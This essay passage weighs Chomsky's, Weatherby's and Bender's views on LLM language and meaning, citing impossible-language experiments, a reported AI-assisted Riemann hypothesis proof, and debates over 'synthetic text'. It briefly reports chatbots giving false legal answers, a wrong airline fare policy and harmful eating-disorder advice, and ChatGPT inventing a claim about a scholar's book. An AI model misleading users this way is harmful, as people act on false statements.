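Chomsky and his co-authors also claimed that LLMs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch. They trained some models on ordinary English and others on the same English changed so that it no longer worked like any human language, for example by shuffling or reversing words, or by putting a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb.

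They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) describes the perplexity curve for English as staying below the curves for the altered versions throughout training, which means that real English was easier for the models to predict.

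*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar result. Its hypothesis, following Chomsky, was that GPT-2 would do equally well on both kinds of language. Instead, the final loss (the exponent in the formula for perplexity) was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a language with an artificial rule of negation, and 1.81 for reversed text. Only one model was trained per language, so the experiment can't show how much the figures would vary between runs, but the gaps are large.

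Other researchers doubt that GPT-2 separates possible languages from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* tested more languages and new alterations, and found that in many cases GPT-2 did not separate them. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that real languages tended to be easier to learn, but that Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. A perplexity cutoff that ruled out the shuffled English as impossible would also rule out those three languages.

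The original comparison also has a problem, which the linguist Tim Hunter raised and *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) takes up. Kallini and colleagues compared a marker right next to the verb with a marker some words away, whose position the model had to find by counting. The model may have struggled with the distance rather than the counting. A fairer test would compare counting with a rule that also spans a distance but depends on phrases, like the agreement between "keys" and "are".

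Together, the experiments show that "with equal facility" was wrong, at least for GPT-2 and many of the invented languages. They don't show that the model has anything like universal grammar. Shuffling separates words that normally help to predict each other, so it would make text harder for almost any program that learns from context. Chomsky can still say that LLMs don't distinguish possible from impossible languages where humans do. But linguists class these languages as impossible largely on theoretical grounds, and nobody has tested whether a child raised on reversed English could learn it.

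The experiments concern grammar and how easily models learn it, so they have very little bearing on Weatherby's claim about meaning. In reversed English, "sheep" still contrasts with "mutton", so the words keep their Saussurean value. Weatherby could still say that an LLM's ordinary English is meaningful if GPT-2 had learned reversed English perfectly, and Chomsky could still deny that the model understands anything if it had failed to learn it at all. The experiments help Weatherby only indirectly, by weakening the essay's charge of "linguistic incompetence".

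### Does Chomsky deny that the output means anything?

In his January 2024 essay in Jacobin, Weatherby compared Chomsky's essay with one by Henry Kissinger and co-authors in the Wall Street Journal. Kissinger thought ChatGPT was as important as the printing press and wanted governments to prepare for it. Weatherby wrote that Chomsky "basically just denies that anything meaningful is even occurring".

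This goes too far as a report of the 2023 essay. Chomsky and colleagues warn that machine learning will "degrade our science and debase our ethics", so they don't dismiss it as nothing, and Weatherby himself notes that they consider it culturally dangerous. They also treat ChatGPT's answers as having content. They say that its remarks on Mars summarise "the standard arguments in the literature" and accuse it of evading the question, neither of which is possible with meaningless strings.

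Chomsky's essay explains at length why ChatGPT doesn't think, but it doesn't explain how the output of a mere pattern matcher could corrupt anyone's ethics. An explanation would have to deal with the text and what readers do with it, and Chomsky's theory leaves both out. Weatherby has found a real gap, but his own theory may not be the only way to fill it, because readers might also be affected by text whose meaning they supply themselves.

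### The Riemann hypothesis

The essay's boldest predictions are about reasoning. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the "deepest flaw" of such programs is their inability to say what could and could not be the case, and that their predictions "will always be superficial and dubious". On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's LLM, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

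ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis states, every zero of the function has real part 1/2. The position of these zeros controls how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They certified it as correct on November 21, after several independent checks.

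A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear statement of what could not be the case, since it rules out any nontrivial zero of the zeta function off the critical line. A defender of the essay could rightly point out that Alpöge guided the work, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Training on problems with checkable answers makes recent models different from the ChatGPT of 2023, but they are still products of machine learning, which is what the essay's "always" was about.

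A stronger defence is that a proof isn't an explanation in the essay's sense. It gives no causes, and 17 million lines may establish that something is true without helping anyone see why. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners had made a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. It is unclear how long this defence will last, because the proof is already getting shorter. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that a 76,000-line version appeared on November 25 and that computer checks confirmed it. The essay's forecast about what machine learning would never do has failed, but a theorem about prime numbers has no bearing on Chomsky's theory of how children acquire grammar.

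The proof is also a problem for Weatherby. He told Manley in 2025 that LLMs have captured language but not intelligence, and that the emergence of superintelligence is an event "that is not occurring". If proving the Riemann hypothesis takes intelligence, a system he describes as a language machine has at least some. If it doesn't, he needs to explain what intelligence is and why the proof isn't an example of it. Without that explanation, he would be open to his own complaint that the critics never say what human core machines lack.

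Weatherby has two possible answers. He told Manley he isn't sure "intelligence" is a coherent idea, and according to *Book Summaries* he considers it a simulacrum, a copy without an original, in people as well as machines. That avoids drawing a line between people and machines, but it also makes the claim that LLMs haven't captured intelligence nearly empty. He could also say he expected LLMs to succeed in mathematics, because he holds that language and mathematics share a form. He bases this partly on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He takes this to mean that formal systems must keep borrowing rules from outside, much as language keeps absorbing new material.

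Wolfendale objects that Gödel's theorem is about inference, meaning what follows from the axioms and what the rules can derive from them. A single bad inference ruins a proof, and we can't identify one by rhyme or association. Wolfendale suggests that language in LLMs is "pre or proto-cognitive" and that training on reasoning moves it towards cognition. This fits the proof better than Weatherby's sharp separation of language from thought. Weatherby could accept it and still hold that LLMs produce meaning without a speaker, but he would have to give up the idea that their language has nothing to do with thought.

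## Where does Weatherby think the "stochastic parrots" argument fails?

Weatherby and Emily Bender agree more than the tone of their writing suggests. *Reckoning with the Mindless Speech of AI* (Robots for the Rest of Us) describes him as thinking it a "colossal mistake" to treat chatbots as people, which Bender has warned against for years. But Bender thinks text produced without intent has no meaning until a reader interprets it, while Weatherby takes LLMs as proof that language requires neither minds nor intentions.

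Weatherby argues that Bender made the speaker's intent the essence of language in reaction to fluent machines, and that her term "synthetic text" marks no real distinction. He also objects that she and her colleagues deny that LLMs produce meaning while saying that LLMs can spread harmful meaning.

### Did fluent machines force a retreat to intent?

Bender and Koller published their intent-based definition two years before ChatGPT, so the dates are against him.

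Since then Bender has, if anything, moved slightly towards granting that language models have some access to meaning. The 2020 paper held that a model trained on form alone couldn't learn even the conventional meanings of words. In a December 2024 interview, WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she said that meaning includes both the conventional meanings that a community shares and what a speaker is trying to get across. She added that a language model has access to "a shadow of the first one", because words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. That access is slight, but conventional meaning is the kind that matters to Weatherby.

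Bender also cites Saussure in support of her position. In her February 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she credits him with the view that language is a system of signs, each of which pairs a form with a meaning (Bender, 2026). On this view, a program that receives only strings receives only half of each sign. Weatherby stresses a different part of Saussure's theory, in which both halves of a sign depend on how it differs from other signs. Both ideas are in the *Course*, so quoting Saussure won't settle their disagreement.

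The complaint is more convincing as a point about theory than as history. Kirschenbaum reports that for Weatherby communicative intent is only a "second order property" of language. Ted Underwood had argued something similar well before Weatherby's book. In *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, a position paper for an October 2021 Princeton roundtable on the parrots paper, Underwood accepted that language models don't represent their own purposes or anyone else's state of mind. But he argued that historians rarely have access to minds either, and still find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose.

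In Weatherby's best example, artists using CLIP, a model that connects words with pictures, found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request produced images in a consistent, cartoonish style. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and its name appears in the captions of many pictures online, so the effect has nothing to do with the dictionary meaning of "unreal". The example shows a phrase acquiring a use that nobody decided to give it. It is not a counterexample to Bender and Koller, however, because their argument covers only models that learn from text alone, and CLIP learned from captioned pictures.

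Bender gives a partial answer in a 2024 lecture, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, where she discusses a sign that reads "Dogs must be carried". The sign has no intentions, but it represents those of whoever put it up, and readers rely on those intentions when they conclude that they needn't go and find a dog. In her view, written texts make the connection between speaker and words less direct but don't break it.

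This works better for signs than for genres. No single author taught readers to expect a fairy tale after "once upon a time," but the convention grew out of many people telling one another stories. Underwood's examples show that a meaning needn't be any one person's message. Weatherby needs the stronger claim that a text can have meaning when nobody is communicating at all.

### A poem on the beach

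Literary scholars had argued about that possibility long before LLMs. In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a wave that leaves a poem on a beach. They held that a text's meaning is simply what its author intended, so marks that a wave makes by accident only resemble words.

The essay was the starting point for *Again Theory*, a forum on "language, meaning, and intent in the time of stochastic ..." that Critical Inquiry published on its blog in June 2023. Matthew Kirschenbaum, who later reviewed Weatherby's book, edited the forum. Lisa Siraganian wrote on "accidental and parasitic language", Hannes Bajohr wrote "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach", and Underwood also contributed.

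Katz (2023), a writing teacher, responded to the forum in *Presence in Language Learning Models* and found its starting point limiting, because if Knapp and Michaels are right, there is little to say about an LLM's texts except that they aren't really texts. Katz also doubts that intention settles what people's own writing means. A student who wants a decent grade may imitate academic prose as best she can, and her teacher may be able to say exactly which phrases she borrowed and how she patched them together. That may be the best available reading of her essay, even though she wouldn't recognise it as anything she had meant.

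Underwood (2023) was more combative in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*. He imagined a graduate student who fell asleep in 1982, woke up in 2022 and saw LLMs as a triumph of cultural theory. French theorists such as Michel Foucault and Roland Barthes had argued that language is a collective system and that authors matter less than readers suppose. Underwood found it ironic that humanists trained on Foucault were now siding with the parrots paper against a theory their own disciplines had invented.

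Underwood also reported, however, that GPT-3 simply continued whatever text it received. To turn it into ChatGPT, developers had to train it to distinguish its own words from the user's and to treat a prompt as an instruction. He concluded that even a language model has to make inferences about speakers and what they want.

This is awkward for Weatherby, because the models were not much use to anyone until something like intent was reintroduced. It is also awkward for Bender. In her 2024 lecture, she asks whether various devices can recognise communicative intent. She says a pocket calculator can to a limited extent, since it can recognise the wish to know the value of an expression, but for ChatGPT she simply answers "No". She may mean that engineers built the calculator to serve that one wish. But ChatGPT can respond to the same wish and many others, so it is hard to see why it should rate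 lower.

### Is all text synthetic?

Bender regularly calls LLM output "synthetic text". In one talk, she asked when, if ever, such text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable". In an October 2025 interview with Gulan, she warned of "unchecked spills of synthetic text" into the information ecosystem.

Weatherby told Manley that the phrase "synthetic text" "makes no sense to me". He said people have treated text as the mark of artifice since Socrates, so all text and all language are synthetic. Book Summaries reports that he also compares LLMs with programs that label images. A network that identifies squirrels computes a mathematical function, and nobody would confuse that function with the concept of a squirrel. An LLM, by contrast, takes in language and puts out language, so Weatherby regards "synthetic text" as a tautology.

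Weatherby uses the word to mean that human convention made language, while Bender uses it to mean that a machine produced a particular passage. A synthetic diamond is a real diamond, and the label tells buyers where it came from. Bender could grant that all language is artificial and still want readers to know when a machine has written to them, which she called the "bare minimum" in a 2024 lecture.

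But the label doesn't do everything Bender wants. Her deeper worry is about accountability, which she explains with an example. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and a friend says yes. The friend is on record as saying that it is raining, and if it isn't, the friend either lied or was misinformed. But the friend isn't on record as recommending the umbrella and can fairly protest, "I didn't say that." Bender calls what a speaker is on record as saying a public commitment, and she asks who takes on the commitments in a chatbot's sentences.

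Sometimes it is clear who answers for a synthetic text. ChatGPT drafted the Vanderbilt statement about a campus shooting, but an office issued it and later apologised for it. In February 2024, as Bender's slides mention, Air Canada had to honour a bereavement fare policy that a chatbot had output, though presumably nobody at the airline had meant to offer those terms. So "synthetic" marks a real difference in how text is produced, but that is a separate matter from whether anyone answers for it.

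### Harm without meaning

Weatherby's most serious complaint is about how the "stochastic parrots" argument explains the harm LLMs do. According to Book Summaries, he says the argument denies that LLMs have language but grants them an "almost mystical power" to produce meaning, "bad meaning, but meaning nonetheless". If the output is meaningless, the critics seem to need to explain how it can spread racism.

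Chomsky's essay has no such explanation, but Bender sets one out in detail in her 2024 lecture. People who know a language can't help interpreting it. She cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed moving geometric shapes to viewers, who attributed personalities to the shapes and made up a story about them. People do far more with words. They start from the standing meaning, add what they know of the situation, imagine an author with a purpose, and then believe or do something in response. The harm comes from what they believe or do, so it can happen even if the machine meant nothing.

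Some of her cases don't involve chatbots. A 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for names that sounded African American brought up different advertising copy from searches for names that sounded white. The advertiser only wanted clicks, but the copy cast suspicion on whoever had the name. Google's search engine used to give confident answers when people asked which language is the ugliest or what terrorists wear on their heads. Any answer presupposes that there is such a language or such headgear. These answers confirm prejudiced users in their prejudice and hurt the people the stereotype targets, who are left with the impression that everyone must believe it.

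A stopped clock can make someone miss a train even though it doesn't know the time, so Weatherby's objection fails as he states it.

Weatherby can still say that readers don't supply the meaning freely. "The meaning is not in the text" is a heading in both of Bender's lectures, and she illustrates it with a Japanese sentence that says, roughly, that according to a teacher, girls like Pokémon more than boys do. People who know no Japanese get nothing from it, and if they look up only "teacher", "boy", "girl", "Pokémon" and "like", they still can't tell who likes what. This shows that readers need to know the language. But people who know Japanese have much less freedom than viewers of moving shapes, because they can't decide that the sentence is about umbrellas.

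Some of the harm also doesn't depend on users imagining a mind behind the text. In 2023 New York City set up a chatbot that gave false answers to legal questions. Its users presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot. They were misled because they believed its sentences, which could be false only because they had definite meanings in English.

Bender can accept this, since she allows that texts have standing meanings for those who know the language. She would add that these meanings belong to English, not to the chatbot. Weatherby could agree, because he locates meaning in the shared system of language. So on the harm done by a false sentence, they differ mainly over whether standing meaning without a speaker counts as "meaning".

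However, the choice of word affects what people investigate. Bender's account leads to questions about readers and about companies that publish text no one will answer for. Underwood argued in 2021 that assuming models lack access to meaning makes their social role harder to grasp. He wrote that critics often prefer to say models are dangerous only because they don't work, and that this keeps them from seeing what people might do with models that do work. He worried, for example, that deepfakes could sustain sealed-off subcultures whose beliefs nobody could contest.

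That is a better version of Weatherby's complaint, because it doesn't depend on Bender having no account of harm. Most of the chatbot cases in her lecture are failures: one chatbot gave harmful advice on an eating disorder helpline, another gave false legal information, and another gave the wrong fare policy. The criticism is less fair to the 2021 paper, which warned of harm from models that work as their users intend, such as extremists using them to fill recruitment boards with fake sympathisers.

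### Words with a history

A wave that leaves a poem on a beach has no connection with English, but an LLM has learned from text that people wrote. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen build on this difference in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

Someone who has come across the name "Thales" only once, in a pub quiz, can still ask when Thales lived. Their question is about Thales even if everything they believe about him is false, because a chain of speakers and writers connects their use of the name to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the strings in an LLM's training text have "natural histories" of this kind, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. "Paris" in a chatbot's answer could then refer to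 Paris, although the model has no senses and nobody intended the answer.

Bender and Koller look for the link between words and the world in what speakers intend. Mandelkern and Linzen disagree and look for it in the history of the words. Weatherby rejects both views. According to Book Summaries, he thinks language is a system of signs in its own right, which the first view confuses with the mind and the second confuses with the world.

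Weatherby's rejection of Mandelkern and Linzen looks hasty. A word can get its reference from its history and its value from its contrasts with other words. "Sheep" and *mouton* differ in value, as Saussure said, but people can still use either word for the animal in the field. Weatherby's further claim that reference is secondary does conflict with Mandelkern and Linzen, but his own best example of what LLMs can reveal makes that claim harder to maintain.

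### The case of Handelman's book

The example concerns packaged semantics, Weatherby's term for the ready-made clusters of words and ideas that LLMs produce by default. In Deontologistics, Wolfendale illustrates it with "vaxx", which tends to appear with "experts", "sheeple", "masking" and "research". Book Summaries describes the Vanderbilt statement as two packages joined, one of "thoughts and prayers" and one of official language about diversity.

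ChatGPT did well when Weatherby asked it about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, the best-known book of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Theodor Adorno. He then asked about a book on the Frankfurt School and mathematics by Matthew Handelman, a colleague with whom he has written an essay. Its answers repeatedly included the false claim that Handelman considers mathematics a social construct.

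Farrell quotes Weatherby's explanation at length. The model had plenty of text about *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to draw on, but far less about the Frankfurt School and mathematics together, so it fell back on what usually accompanies those words. Scholars in the area often say that mathematics is socially constructed. The far right, whose antisemitic conspiracy theory of "cultural Marxism" blames Adorno's circle for corrupting America, often ridicules critical theory for supposedly holding that view. Weatherby concludes that LLMs can be "forensic" about ideology, because their mistakes reveal which ideas often appear together.

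Weatherby introduces his explanation of the phrase with "I would venture a guess". Book Summaries omits this hedge and attributes the mistake to the conspiracy theory alone. The output shows that ChatGPT filled a gap with a common association, but not whether that association came from conspiracy theorists or scholars. Both groups use the phrase, and the scholars' use would be enough to explain the mistake. To investigate the source, researchers with access to a model's training text could count how often each group uses the phrase. They could also train a model without the far-right pages and see whether the mistake disappears.

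Weatherby's example also relies on reference. ChatGPT's summary can be mistaken only if it is about Handelman's book, and Weatherby knows it is mistaken because he compared it with the book. If Handelman had argued that mathematics is a social construct, the relations between "Frankfurt School", "mathematics" and "socially constructed" would have been the same, but the summary would have been correct. Weatherby can answer that he never denied that language refers, only that reference comes first. But anyone looking for ideology in a model's errors has to establish the facts first.

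### Parroting under another name?

Weatherby rejects the "stochastic parrots" argument but describes LLMs as sources of stock phrases and well-worn ideas. REINCANTAMENTO asks whether this is "simply parroting under a more flattering description". It answers that a parrot repeats fragments of the content it has heard, whereas packaged semantics repeats form, the ways people tend to say things.

The Handelman case supports this answer. ChatGPT repeated a habit of association, but it composed a claim about Handelman that quite possibly nobody had written before. A program that copied would have returned the publisher's description of the book or a line from a review.

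The answer is less fair to Bender, who never said that models only copy. In the 2021 definition, models join linguistic forms according to probabilities, and in the WHYY interview she said that the pieces can be as small as sequences of letters. A stochastic parrot in her sense might well have produced the sentence about Handelman. She and Weatherby largely agree about how a model produces such a sentence, but she takes it as evidence that nobody is speaking, while he takes it as evidence of how formulaic the surrounding culture already is.

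Bender rejects the suggestion that people are parrots too. In her 2024 lecture she calls it dehumanising, because the people who make it are surely aware of their own agency yet cast doubt on hers. She told WHYY that people do reuse phrases, but that they do so because the phrases are meaningful to them. Weatherby's claim about culture doesn't contradict this, since an administrator who writes "thoughts and prayers" may be sincerely upset even though the phrase is ready-made.

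### Bender's advice to the humanities

Bender doesn't appear to have replied to Weatherby directly. The *Media* page on her website lists her opinion pieces and press interviews, and none from 2025 or 2026 has his name in its title. But in her February 2026 lecture, she addressed humanities scholars, the readers he most wants to persuade, and gave them nearly the opposite of his advice.

Weatherby wants them to learn how the models work and to use them for studying ideology. Bender urges them to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research, and says each refusal makes the next one easier. She argues that using a chatbot in place of a search engine cuts knowledge off from the people and places it came from. She also says nobody designs these machines to be in relationships or to make meaning jointly with anyone. Weatherby accepts some of this. He told Manley that LLMs don't learn in dialogue,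 which "we take to be a central feature" of how people develop and use language, but he doesn't think this stops their output from being language.

Bender also told her audience that the people selling AI want them to believe "that what matters is just the text". She wants scholars to explain what else they do, including how they relate to other people while they read and write. She was criticizing companies, but her remark also applies to structuralists. Weatherby could reply that a scholar can study the text by itself without believing that nothing else matters, much as Bender and Koller separated form from meaning to ask what a machine could learn from form.
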